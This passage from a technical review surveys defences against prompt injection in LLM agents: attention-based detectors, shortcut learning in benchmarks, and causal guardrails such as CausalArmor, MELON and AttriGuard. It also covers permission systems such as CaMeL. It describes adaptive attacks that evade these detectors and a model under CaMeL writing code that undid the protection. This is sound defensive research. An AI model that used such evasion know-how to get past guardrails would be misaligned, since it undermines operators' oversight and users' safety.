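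The wording of the attacks could also explain part of the pattern. Gupta and Tembey did not compare successful and failed runs of the same injection. If blunt injections failed more often, a detector that responds to blunt wording would do better on failed attacks, regardless of what the model recognized. Qin and colleagues have more direct evidence that detecting an injection and predicting whether it will compromise the agent are different tasks, since BASIS needed a separate attention probe to predict compromise well.

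This is also not a fair comparison of the five original methods. PIShield normally receives only the outside data, but here it also received the user's task, which is itself an instruction. The Jacobian lens used the first 20 tokens of the response, so in this form it could not stop an attack before the model started answering.

### Reconciling 0.57 with 0.949

The two studies of Attention Tracker differ most obviously in input format. Gupta and Tembey use the same simple template for every input: a single user message with one field for the task and another for the external content. Nothing else separates the two, and the model answers without calling tools. This format is close to the single-turn inputs for which Hung and colleagues designed the detector, unlike AgentDojo's long, structured tool results. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that their template makes the boundary between trusted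 and untrusted text clearer than it may be in a real agent's input.

The definition of an attack also explains some of the difference. The 0.949 covers only successful attacks on one model. Over all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, and these are the figures to compare with Kawasaki and Lee's 0.57. If many of the AgentDojo injections failed, that would have lowered Attention Tracker's score there too. Gupta and Tembey's study also used much newer and larger models.

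Neither study ran a direct test, which would place the same injections in both formats, run the same model on them and record which attacks succeed. The 0.949 score is good evidence that attention can detect compromise in simple prompts, but without such a test, it isn't good evidence that Attention Tracker would do so in a working agent.

### Shortcuts in the test data

A detector can get a high AUROC by learning a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate attacks from harmless inputs in a particular test set. Length is an obvious candidate, because adding an injection to a text makes it longer.

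In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested injection detection on an agent that operates websites by reading screenshots and text. They replayed 80 recorded tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and trained linear probes on its hidden states to detect injections in one step of each task. For injections in tool results, the probe's AUROC was 0.771. A classifier that used only four simple numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version, had a perfect score of 1.000.

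That classifier would be useless in practice, since an operator never has the clean version for comparison. Its perfect score follows from how the researchers built the test set, which shows that the set can't establish whether a detector responds to an injection's content. When Li and colleagues compared the injections with harmless added text of roughly equal length, the tool-result probe's AUROC fell to 0.362, meaning it usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious.

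The paper also tested injections displayed as a banner on the screenshot, where a probe scored 0.998, the figure in the paper's title. The next test changed only the banner's text.

| Banner | AUROC against screenshots with no banner | AUROC of the real injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Real injection | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
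| Blank rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the injection from gibberish, so it was apparently detecting that the banner contained text. It could partly distinguish the injection from a harmless instruction, so it may also have learned something about the content. The test set had only 20 tasks, so the intervals are wide, running from 0.33 to 0.65 for the comparison with gibberish.

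The LLMail-Inject results may have a similar weakness. That dataset contains only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had a language model remove the injection from each email to make a harmless version. The harmless version will therefore usually be shorter than the attack. Since longer data tends to lower the focus score, some of Attention Tracker's 0.89 could be due to length alone.

A detector can also learn to recognize which dataset an input came from. Researchers often combine several datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. If every email from one company's archive is harmless, a detector can classify them correctly by recognizing the archive's style.

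Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to measure how much this inflates the results of probes on hidden states. The usual test holds back some examples from every dataset. The stricter test holds back a whole dataset, so the probe is tested on a source that was not in its training data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower in the stricter test.

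Results for a single dataset could be even less predictable. Fomin's probes for Llama and the small Qwen-3.5-2B both looked nearly perfect in the usual test. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of the training data, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the Qwen probe caught none.

Another classifier identified an input's dataset from Llama's hidden states with 89% accuracy, so the information needed for this shortcut was available. But Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Disabling 14 features that seemed to depend on the dataset hardly changed the AUROC, and seven standard methods for making classifiers generalize better did not close the gap.

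Fomin tested hidden states rather than attention, which may be somewhat less prone to this problem because attention shares contain less information about the particular words in an input. When Kawasaki and Lee trained on one dataset and tested on another, a classifier based on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. But AttnDA's drop from 0.94 to about 0.65 on AgentDojo shows that attention-based detectors can still depend heavily on their training data.

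Training a model to resist injections can also teach it shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained this way refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, apparently because the attacks in its training data usually came last. Without that training, the model refused the second question 4% of the time.

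### Thresholds and adaptive attacks

Attention Tracker can also fail because of its threshold, even when its AUROC is perfect. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran Attention Tracker on two single-turn benchmarks with ordinary, non-adaptive attacks. Its AUROC was 1.00 on both. At the threshold it used, it made no mistakes on the first benchmark but missed 69% of the attacks on the second, where a different threshold would have separated attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly.

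When the researchers designed attacks to evade the detector, Attention Tracker missed 66% of them on one benchmark and 100% on the other.

Every attack that got past the detector also succeeded against the model, Qwen2-1.5B. In this small model, at least, an attack could keep the focus score normal and still take control of the answer. This is evidence against the idea that an injection must visibly draw attention away from the user's instruction to work. The attacker needed access to the model's internals, which someone emailing a company's agent would not normally have. But anyone can download an open model, so an operator who runs one can't rely on attackers lacking that access. Neither Kawasaki and Lee nor Gupta and Tembey tested attacks designed to fool their detectors.

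### What it costs to run a detector

Businesses that use a closed model over the internet normally can't run an attention-based detector on it, because they can't see the model's attention weights. Many of the most capable agents use closed models.

One alternative is to run the same text through a small open model and look for injections there. Zou and colleagues suggest this for PIShield when the main model is closed, and they give Llama-3.1-8B as one option for the detector. This can work for detecting whether the text contains an injection, since that depends only on the text. It is much less suitable for detecting whether the main model has been compromised, since the small model may follow an injection that the main model would ignore, or the reverse. Using a second model would therefore lose the main advantage that Attention Tracker showed in Gupta and Tembey's comparison.

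Memory is a problem even with full access. Models normally run with optimized software that computes attention in small blocks and never stores all the attention weights. To get these weights, both pairs of researchers had to use a slower standard method. As a result, Attention Tracker needed 7.9 gigabytes of extra memory for an input of 2,048 tokens in Kawasaki and Lee's test, compared with 0.5 gigabytes for a classifier based on hidden states.

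The extra memory grows roughly with the square of the input's length, because every head stores a weight for every pair of tokens. By that rule, an input of 8,192 tokens would need about 16 times as much extra memory, or around 126 gigabytes. Agents often process longer inputs. Saving only the last token's weights would avoid most of this extra memory for Attention Tracker and AttnDA, but Kawasaki and Lee leave that for future work. AlignSentinel would benefit less, because it needs the weights from every token of the tool result.

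Newer models may also have fewer attention weights to measure. Qwen3.6-35B uses ordinary attention in only one of every four layers. Attention Tracker still found 19 usable heads in that model and produced its best result for successful attacks, so this isn't yet a serious obstacle.

The training data may be the largest expense. Kawasaki and Lee conclude that anyone using these detectors with agents should train them on samples from agents. The operator would have to collect tool results like those the agent will encounter, add injections to some, and train the detector using the agent's own model. Because the detector reads individual attention heads in that model, the operator would have to retrain the detector after changing models.

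## Can a guardrail find what caused an agent's action?

A guardrail, software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, can often detect whether a proposed tool call depends on the user's request or on outside text. It removes or weakens one of them and checks whether the agent would still be likely to make the call. This measures influence directly, whereas the detectors in the last three sections mostly inferred it from attention. But it takes extra computation and shows only what the call depended on, not whether the user would have approved it.

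### The margin between the user and outside text

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out attribution, which removes one part of the input at a time. For a proposed tool call Y and an input C, the influence of a part X is

Δ_X = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

P is the probability that a model would write Y, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. Dividing by it keeps long calls from getting larger scores just because they are long. The guardrail computes this score for the user's request (Δ_U) and for each tool result (Δ_S), and flags a tool result if

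Δ_S − Δ_U > −τ

The left side is how much more the tool result supports the call than the request does. By default, τ is 0, and the guardrail flags any tool result with more influence than the request. Raising τ makes it flag more tool results.

Suppose an agent proposes a 20-token call in each of two cases. In the first, the user asked for an inbox summary, and the call forwards the inbox to a stranger. In the second, the user asked the agent to answer a colleague's email, and the call sends the answer. The log-probabilities are made up.

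| | Forwarding the inbox | Answering the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with the full input | −4 | −4 |
| Without the user's request | −6 | −50 |
| Without the email | −44 | −30 |
| Influence of the request, per token | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Influence of the email, per token | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Margin | 1.9 | −1.0 |

With τ at 0, the guardrail flags only the first email, but at 1.5 it would flag both, even though the second agent is doing what the user asked. The colleague's email has a lot of influence on the answer, as it should, but the user's request has more.

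Low influence from the user's request is a poor sign of prompt injection by itself. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can also lose track of the request through an ordinary mistake, in which case no single tool result may stand out.

Like other measures based on deletion, leave-one-out scores can miss an instruction that arrives in more than one place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence across several sources, and they suggest that future versions remove groups of sources together. They also argue that attacks in natural language usually depend on one decisive passage. Their examples are AgentDojo injections in which one instruction leads to several actions, so the examples don't really test instructions divided between sources.

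### What CausalArmor does with a flag

CausalArmor checks only actions with serious side effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. It has four steps.

1. A smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, scores the proposed call with the full input, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. It does this in one batch.
2. Another language model rewrites each flagged tool result, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the user's request.
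3. The software replaces the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder.
4. The agent chooses again from the cleaned input, and the software executes its new choice without a second check.

The third step exists because an agent may already have accepted the injected instruction in its own reasoning. When Kim and colleagues left this step out, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The difference is small, but it fits the earlier evidence that an agent's reasoning helps determine whether it complies.

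Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of an unauthorized action in a task of T steps:

T × M × e^−(β + γ)

M is the number of malicious actions available. β is the gap in log-probability between the right action and the most likely malicious one when the flagged text is absent, and γ is the further gap the rewritten text adds. With ten steps and five malicious actions, a combined gap of 5 gives a limit of 34%, and a gap of 10 gives 0.2%. The proof assumes that both gaps are positive, so it gives no guarantee when the margin test misses an injection or the rewriting fails to neutralize it, which are the cases a defender would worry about.

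### Running the agent a second time

Two other guardrails compare the agent's actual tool calls instead of their probabilities. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice at each step, once normally and once with the user's request masked. In the masked run, a neutral prompt replaces the request and asks the agent to summarize the tool results and carry out any instructions in them. If a call in the normal run closely resembles one from the masked run, the call apparently didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON stops the agent.

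The masked run has no user task to finish first, so it may carry out an injection several steps before the normal run does. MELON therefore keeps a list of every call the masked run has made. It also ignores the text around the calls, which can differ between the runs even when the calls match. Including that text raised the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 0.95% to 17.3%.

Zhu and colleagues compare the two runs so that an agent can carry on with its work if it is ignoring an injection. A simpler guardrail could raise an alarm whenever the masked run made any tool call, but it would detect only that an injection was present, even if the agent was ignoring it.

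In 48 of 66 attacks examined that got past MELON, the attacker's goal needed only a text reply, such as recommending an expensive purchase, and MELON checks only tool calls. In another ten, the agent in the normal run reused information it already had, while the agent in the masked run called a tool to get it, so the calls didn't match.

MELON also raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, not errors, which is debatable because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions. A later audit tested similar guardrails on authorized actions.

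MELON is called "provable", but the guarantee is for a version that averages many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt, and the main experiments used only one masked run. The guarantee also assumes that attacks score above the alarm threshold on average and that the runs' errors are independent. But an attack that gets past one masked run may well get past the others.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request unchanged and weakens the outside text. A language model rewrites the tool results, turning structured data into plain sentences and direct commands into reports of what the text says. An optional third kind of rewriting weakens arguments that an action is necessary. The agent then runs again on the rewritten results with the same record of its past actions. Keeping that record fixed prevents small, harmless differences between the runs from building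 up.

A tool call survives if it appears again in the second run, where the outside text is weaker. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the call still serves the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call that doesn't survive and lets the agent continue, with a warning in place of the tool's result. MELON, by contrast, treats a call as suspicious if it still appears when the user's request is removed.

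The rewritten text is used only for the check. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini act on it directly, the agent completed 62% of its harmless tasks, compared with 71% under the normal design. Rewriting only the structured data let 12.2% of attacks succeed, and rewriting the commands as well reduced this to zero.

### Finding the passage and then judging it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes its first stage as finding "causally influential" text, but this stage uses attention, as AttnTrace does, and doesn't test the effect of removing text. Llama-3.1-8B reads the user's task, the outside text and the agent's action, and AgentWatcher averages the attention from the action to each earlier token. It then finds the three short stretches with the most attention and keeps some text around each, about 630 tokens in total.

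In the second stage, another small model checks those passages for an injection using a written list of rules. One rule covers text meant to divert the agent from the user's task, and another exempts instructions that the task needs. An operator can read and change the rules, and the model gives its reasons, so its decisions are easier to check than a trained classifier's score. But the model is instructed to report an injection even if it didn't affect the agent's action, so an alarm doesn't show that the agent was compromised.

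The rules seem to matter more than the attribution, at least on AgentDojo. When Wang and colleagues skipped the first stage and gave the second model all the text, the attack success rate stayed at 0% to 1%, and the agent completed 70% of its harmless tasks instead of 71%. The first stage helped somewhat on long documents. For example, on a set of long code files, it lowered the success rate of a simple attack from 10% to 3%.

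### Attack success, completed tasks and cost

All four guardrails stopped nearly all the standard attacks in AgentDojo. The table gives averages over the attacks in each study. Task completion was measured with no attack present.

| Guardrail and agent | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80% → 68% | About twice the model calls |
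| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% → 0.1% | 93% → 87% | 22% more time when there is no attack |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 58% → 67% | 2.8 times the running time under attack |
| AgentWatcher, GPT-4o-mini | 22% → 0–1% | 73% → 71% | 8.2 seconds per check |

These rows can't be used to rank the guardrails, because the agents and attacks differ. He and colleagues also left out 62 of 944 attack cases, in which the attacker needed only a text reply or the user had handed the decision to outside content. Their 0% therefore doesn't cover the kinds of attack that MELON most often missed. The rise in completed tasks with AttriGuard might come partly from an added instruction to make independent tool calls together. With Llama 3.3 70B, the completion rate fell from 60% to 54%.

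Kim and colleagues compared two of the guardrails, CausalArmor and MELON, on Claude Sonnet 4. Both kept the attack success rate below 0.5%. CausalArmor completed 82% of the harmless tasks and took 1.27 times as long as an undefended agent, while MELON completed 74% and took 2.31 times as long. Under attack, CausalArmor completed about 83% of the users' tasks and MELON about 42%. MELON ends the task when it detects an attack, while CausalArmor cleans the text and continues.

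Results for the same guardrail can also vary between studies. When MELON guarded Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's best-known attack succeeded 0.8% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' test and 15.2% of the time in He and colleagues'. Differences in wording or setup could explain the gap, but it is still a reason to be cautious about any single figure.

Results on the other benchmarks were similar. AttriGuard stopped all 400 attacks sampled from Agent Security Bench. AgentWatcher lowered the success rate of InjecAgent's basic attack from 24% to 4%, and that of the attacks in WASP, which tests web agents, from 31% to 2%. On AgentDyn, a newer and harder benchmark, no attack succeeded against AgentWatcher, but the agent completed only 48% of its harmless tasks.

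A guardrail also has fewer successful attacks to prevent in newer agents. The same attack succeeded 32% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% against Gemini 3 Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor prevented most of the remaining compromises, but the agent also completed about six fewer of every hundred harmless tasks.

### Attackers who know about the guardrail

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacking language model rewrites a shop's product records to fit the conversation. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 3.7%. The attacker adapts to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues don't describe it as knowing how CausalArmor works, so this is not quite an adaptive attack. They warn that someone who knew which model did the scoring could optimize against it.

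He and colleagues ran a true adaptive attack. Their automated attacker received a description of the guardrail and information about its decisions, and it had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, it succeeded in 82% of the cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard. With 500 attempts, its success rate rose to 90% against MELON and stayed the same against AttriGuard. Neither guardrail had let any non-adaptive attack through in these cases.

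The advantage over MELON is far too large to be chance, although AttriGuard's 6.6% comes from only four successes, with a 95% interval of 3% to 16%. Because He and colleagues both designed and tested AttriGuard, an independent attack would be more convincing. MELON may be especially vulnerable because its masked run hides the user's request, and an injection can depend on that request, as Chang and colleagues noted.

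All the attacks that beat AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a certain website. Visiting a website can look like a reasonable way to get more information for the user's task. The attacker could therefore replace a command with a mild suggestion, and the agent still made the tool call after AttriGuard had weakened the text. Making an injection less forceful doesn't help much when the agent finds the injected idea useful.

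### What these tests add to attention

Attention sinks and long emails can mislead attention-based detectors, but they should matter much less to a guardrail that compares the agent's call with and without the text. This guardrail can also run when the agent attempts a risky action, using the call itself as evidence.

An attention-based detector needs only the agent's normal run, but MELON and AttriGuard have to run the agent again. CausalArmor does its scoring in one batch, but the batch contains a nearly complete copy of the input for every tool result, so the computation grows quickly in long tasks.

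MELON and AttriGuard need no access to the model's internals, so they work with closed models. CausalArmor needs log-probabilities and AgentWatcher needs attention weights, but both get them from a separate open model that serves as a substitute. Because the agent has already chosen its call, CausalArmor's substitute only has to estimate which text supports that call, not predict whether the agent will follow an injection. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor stopped nearly all the attacks when the substitute had more than 12 billion parameters and missed more when it was smaller. CausalArmor and AgentWatcher still measure what influences the substitute, which could differ from what influenced the agent.

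### Tracing causes through a whole task

An investigator can use similar methods after an agent has finished. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, first reveal the record of a task to the model one component at a time, such as a message or a tool result. The component that most increases the log-probability of the final action is the leading suspect. They then score each sentence s in that component:

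score(s) = log P(action | s alone) − log P(action | everything up to that component except s)

This score is the sum of two measures, one for whether the sentence is necessary for the action and one for whether it is sufficient. The log-probability of the action given the full text appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels out. A sentence scores highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the action is unlikely without it.

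In one case, a user asked an agent to read the latest email about a project. The email contained an injection, and the agent sent private address details to an outsider. The method picked out the email from the whole record, then the injected instruction within it. An investigator would want this information after a breach, but this is a single case, and the instruction was blatant.

Qian and colleagues had eight such records, covering harmless and undesirable behavior. In 94% of cases, their method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. Those figures correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of only two.

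Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger and harder test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 records from AgentDojo and a second security benchmark, Agent3Sigma, and labeled the main cause of one action in each. The cause was typically two to four components before the action, but in one record it was 23 components before.

Some records contain an injection that the agent ignored. In one example, the agent read an injected instruction and completed the user's task anyway, so the label marks the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distractor.

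The table shows how often two methods ranked the labeled cause first.

| Action to explain | Revealing components in order | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the user's task, AgentDojo | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action, AgentDojo | 35% | 60% |
| Unsafe action, Agent3Sigma's multi-turn tasks | 31% | 60% |

Language models helped write the labels, so these figures measure agreement with the labels, not with a known cause. Even so, neither method is reliable across all kinds of action. Leave-one-out did better on unsafe actions, which is encouraging for a guardrail like CausalArmor, but for legitimate actions it often ranked something else above the labeled cause. CausalArmor has an easier task because it compares only the user's request with the tool results. If it makes the same kind of mistake, it will trigger an unnecessary rewrite and a second run, and the rewrite could remove something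 the agent needs.

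## Does strong outside influence mean an action is unauthorized?

Strong outside influence does not mean an action is unauthorized. An agent's action often depends heavily on outside information it needs to do what the user asked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. A banking tool supplies the number. The agent can't make the payment without it, so the tool result strongly influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient.

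| Payment | Who chose the recipient | Source of the account number | Authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice, with her number in the request | User | User | Yes |
| To Alice, with her number looked up | User | Banking tool | Yes |
| To Mallory, as outside text suggested | Outsider | Outside text | No |

An influence measure tends to group the last two payments together because both depend on outside text, but a guardrail needs to group the first two.

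### Moving one value

Ahad and colleagues first looked at sensitive actions in benchmark tasks with no attack. When the user had supplied the value the action needed, the user's request outweighed the tool results 75% of the time. When the agent had to look the value up, the share fell to about 17%. Each figure comes from only about ten actions, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

They therefore built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. Each case has one version where the user supplies a needed value and another where a legitimate tool supplies the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect are the same in both versions.

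They scored both versions with CausalArmor's margin, which is the tool result's influence minus the request's. A higher margin means the action looks more like an attack. Moving the value to the tool raised the margin in all 24 cases with either scoring model, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B.

The shift is so large because the model can copy an account number that is in its input but otherwise has to guess it. As a rough example, suppose a payment call has 20 tokens, 8 of which are the digits of an account number. The model can copy the number with near certainty, but has a one in ten chance of guessing each digit. Removing the text that contains the number therefore lowers the call's log-probability by 8 × ln 10, or 18.4, which is 0.92 per token. Moving the number from the request to the tool result lowers the request's influence by 0.92 and raises the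 tool's by 0.92, so the margin rises by 1.84. In the real cases, Ahad and colleagues traced at least 96% of the shift to the value that had moved.

The score is doing what an influence measure should do. The trouble starts when a guardrail treats it as a measure of permission.

### A real violation

The researchers also compared each authorized action with an unauthorized one of the same type, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorized actions looked more like attacks, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the signal contains some information about authorization. But the harmless change moved the score farther on average, and did so in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama and in 14 with Gemma.

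This comparison probably makes the guardrail look worse than it is. The authorized and unauthorized payments both take their account number from outside text, so changing the recipient leaves the largest source of influence in place, while the harmless change moves it. It matters more whether any threshold can separate authorized and unauthorized actions.

None of the thresholds cleanly separated unauthorized actions from authorized ones. At CausalArmor's default threshold of 0, the Llama scores flagged 75% of the unauthorized actions but also 63% of the authorized ones. With Gemma, the figures were 92% and 73%. Thresholds strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

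A false alarm in CausalArmor is less serious than one in a guardrail that blocks actions, because it only triggers a rewrite. In a separate test on 26 harmless decisions, Ahad and colleagues' version raised an alarm on 18, and each rewrite took about 2.4 seconds. Ahad and colleagues did not show that these alarms made tasks fail.

### AgentWatcher and the cost of a flag

AgentWatcher checks influential passages against written rules, so it could in principle distinguish Alice's account number from an instruction to pay Mallory. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of the authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 unauthorized actions and all 24 authorized ones.

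The second result is unsurprising, since AgentWatcher has to report an injection even if the agent ignored it, and the conflicting text was present whichever action the agent took. The harm comes from the software's response to a flag, which in the version Ahad and colleagues tested is to cancel the pending tool calls and delete the earlier tool results. The agent therefore also loses information it needs for the user's task.

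On 200 inputs containing attacks, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. The two-percentage-point fall that Wang and colleagues reported for AgentWatcher was on tasks without attacks, so the results are compatible. A guardrail can have little effect on normal use and still let an attacker stop the agent from completing tasks.

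### AttriGuard at the checkpoint and in full runs

AttriGuard automatically allows a tool call if a second run, with the outside text weakened, produces an identical call. If the two calls differ only in their details, another model judges them. Ahad and colleagues ran the check ten times on each matched action.

| Result | Authorized calls (of 240) | Unauthorized calls (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
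| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But far fewer unauthorized calls reached it, because the second run had often produced the same call. Weakening the text had apparently not been enough to prevent those calls, although the researchers did not establish why. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. This is evidence that the check did not reliably separate the two kinds of call, but not that AttriGuard favors attackers, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

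AttriGuard did much better in complete runs. Ahad and colleagues ran agents on 14 benchmark tasks, five times in each condition, and recorded the final outcomes.

| Outside text | Unauthorized outcome, without → with AttriGuard | User's intended outcome, without → with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% → 0% | 59% → 50% |
| Agrees with the user | 0% → 0% | 86% → 74% |
| Conflicts with the user | 24.3% → 2.9% | 54% → 67% |

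The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more of users' intended outcomes when the text conflicted with the request. Instead, intended outcomes rose from 54% to 67%. That rise could be chance, but the fall in unauthorized outcomes is statistically significant.

The two tests differ partly because an agent continues after a block. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and none of those runs reached the intended outcome. The first test also gave AttriGuard equal numbers of authorized and unauthorized calls, whereas real agents usually propose authorized ones.

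Ahad and colleagues also found a flaw in the version of AttriGuard they tested. Blocking one set of calls sometimes caused the software to skip its check on the next set. Of 168 sensitive calls in the protected runs, 18 went unchecked, and two of these had the unauthorized effect. Only two protected runs ended in an unauthorized outcome, so this flaw, rather than a wrong judgment, apparently caused both. A small patch restored the check in a controlled test, and the researchers have disclosed the problem.

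Ordinary task scores can miss such failures. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as completed even though the authorized effect had not happened.

### How far the criticism reaches

The audit shows that the strength of outside influence on an action does not always indicate whether it is authorized, but not how often this mismatch occurs in practice. Ahad and colleagues constructed the 24 cases to show the mismatch and chose the actions to score instead of letting an agent propose them. They had no released code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. The complete runs used a single fixed conflicting instruction, not an adaptive attack.

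AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, had anticipated part of the criticism. They left out tasks where the user had delegated the decision to outside content, and they acknowledge that measuring causes cannot establish whether such content is genuine. But they intend AttriGuard to handle partial delegation. In their example, a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack. The case of Alice's account number involves even less delegation, since the tool supplies only a detail, so the audit's results are a fair criticism of AttriGuard.

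Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher handles delegation through rules, one of which treats instructions as harmless if they come from the source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, for example, instructions in that email are acceptable. This reduces false alarms, but it also gives Alice's email more authority than the user may have intended, since the user only asked the agent to read it.

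### Checking permission directly

Another approach is to record where each value came from and state in advance what it may be used for. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 system. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describe it as working in four steps.

1. A language model that sees only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, writes a short program for the task. For Alice, the program would look up her account number and send money to it.
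2. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text when necessary and returns the values the program asks for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a written policy. A policy might accept an account number from the bank's contact list but not from an email.

Injected text can change a value or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new tool call. The policy covers the values. Together, the program and the policy distinguish the three payments in the Alice example, however strongly the tool result influenced each one.

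The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. They also tested their own agent, RANDORI, which uses a similar design.

| System and model | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
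| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, and the CaMeL counts leave out runs that didn't finish. Still, writing the plan before reading outside text evidently stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the few that remained, but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The policy checks would matter more against attackers who only wanted to change a value, such as the recipient of a payment the user had requested.

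CaMeL is also slow. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 165 seconds per task under attack, compared with 11 seconds for an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against it, but it completed only 38% of the harmless tasks, about 20 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent.

### Letting the plan grant permission

RANDORI recovers many of the lost tasks by allowing exceptions in the plan. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the model can mark the file's contents as acceptable for that payment when it writes the plan. It writes the plan before reading any outside text, so an injection can't add an exception. Without exceptions, the share of tasks completed fell from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75% to 63% with Qwen3.7-plus.

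Garby and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that RANDORI's labels follow every flow of information through its programs unless an exception allows otherwise. Such proofs are useful because tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL, for example, relabels a variable only when the program changes it, so a program can reveal a secret through a variable it leaves unchanged.

The proof doesn't cover bad exceptions. Both attacks that succeeded against RANDORI replaced the contents of a file after the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment the file specified. The agent followed the user's request, and every label was correct. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information tracking rather than a fault in one system, since other systems have failed on similar cases or excluded them. They also saw a model working under CaMeL undo CaMeL's protection when told to follow a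 file's instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which worked because the policy checks were off.

Other systems check permission in different ways. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which checks an agent's code before running it so that the code can use only the abilities it was given. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials on AgentDojo. *AGATE* (2026) checks both whether an action is authorized and where its contents came from, but has trouble when an agent rewrites a value or legitimately reuses outside text. PACT (2026) sets separate rules for each part of a tool call, so a web page may supply the body of an email but never its recipient.

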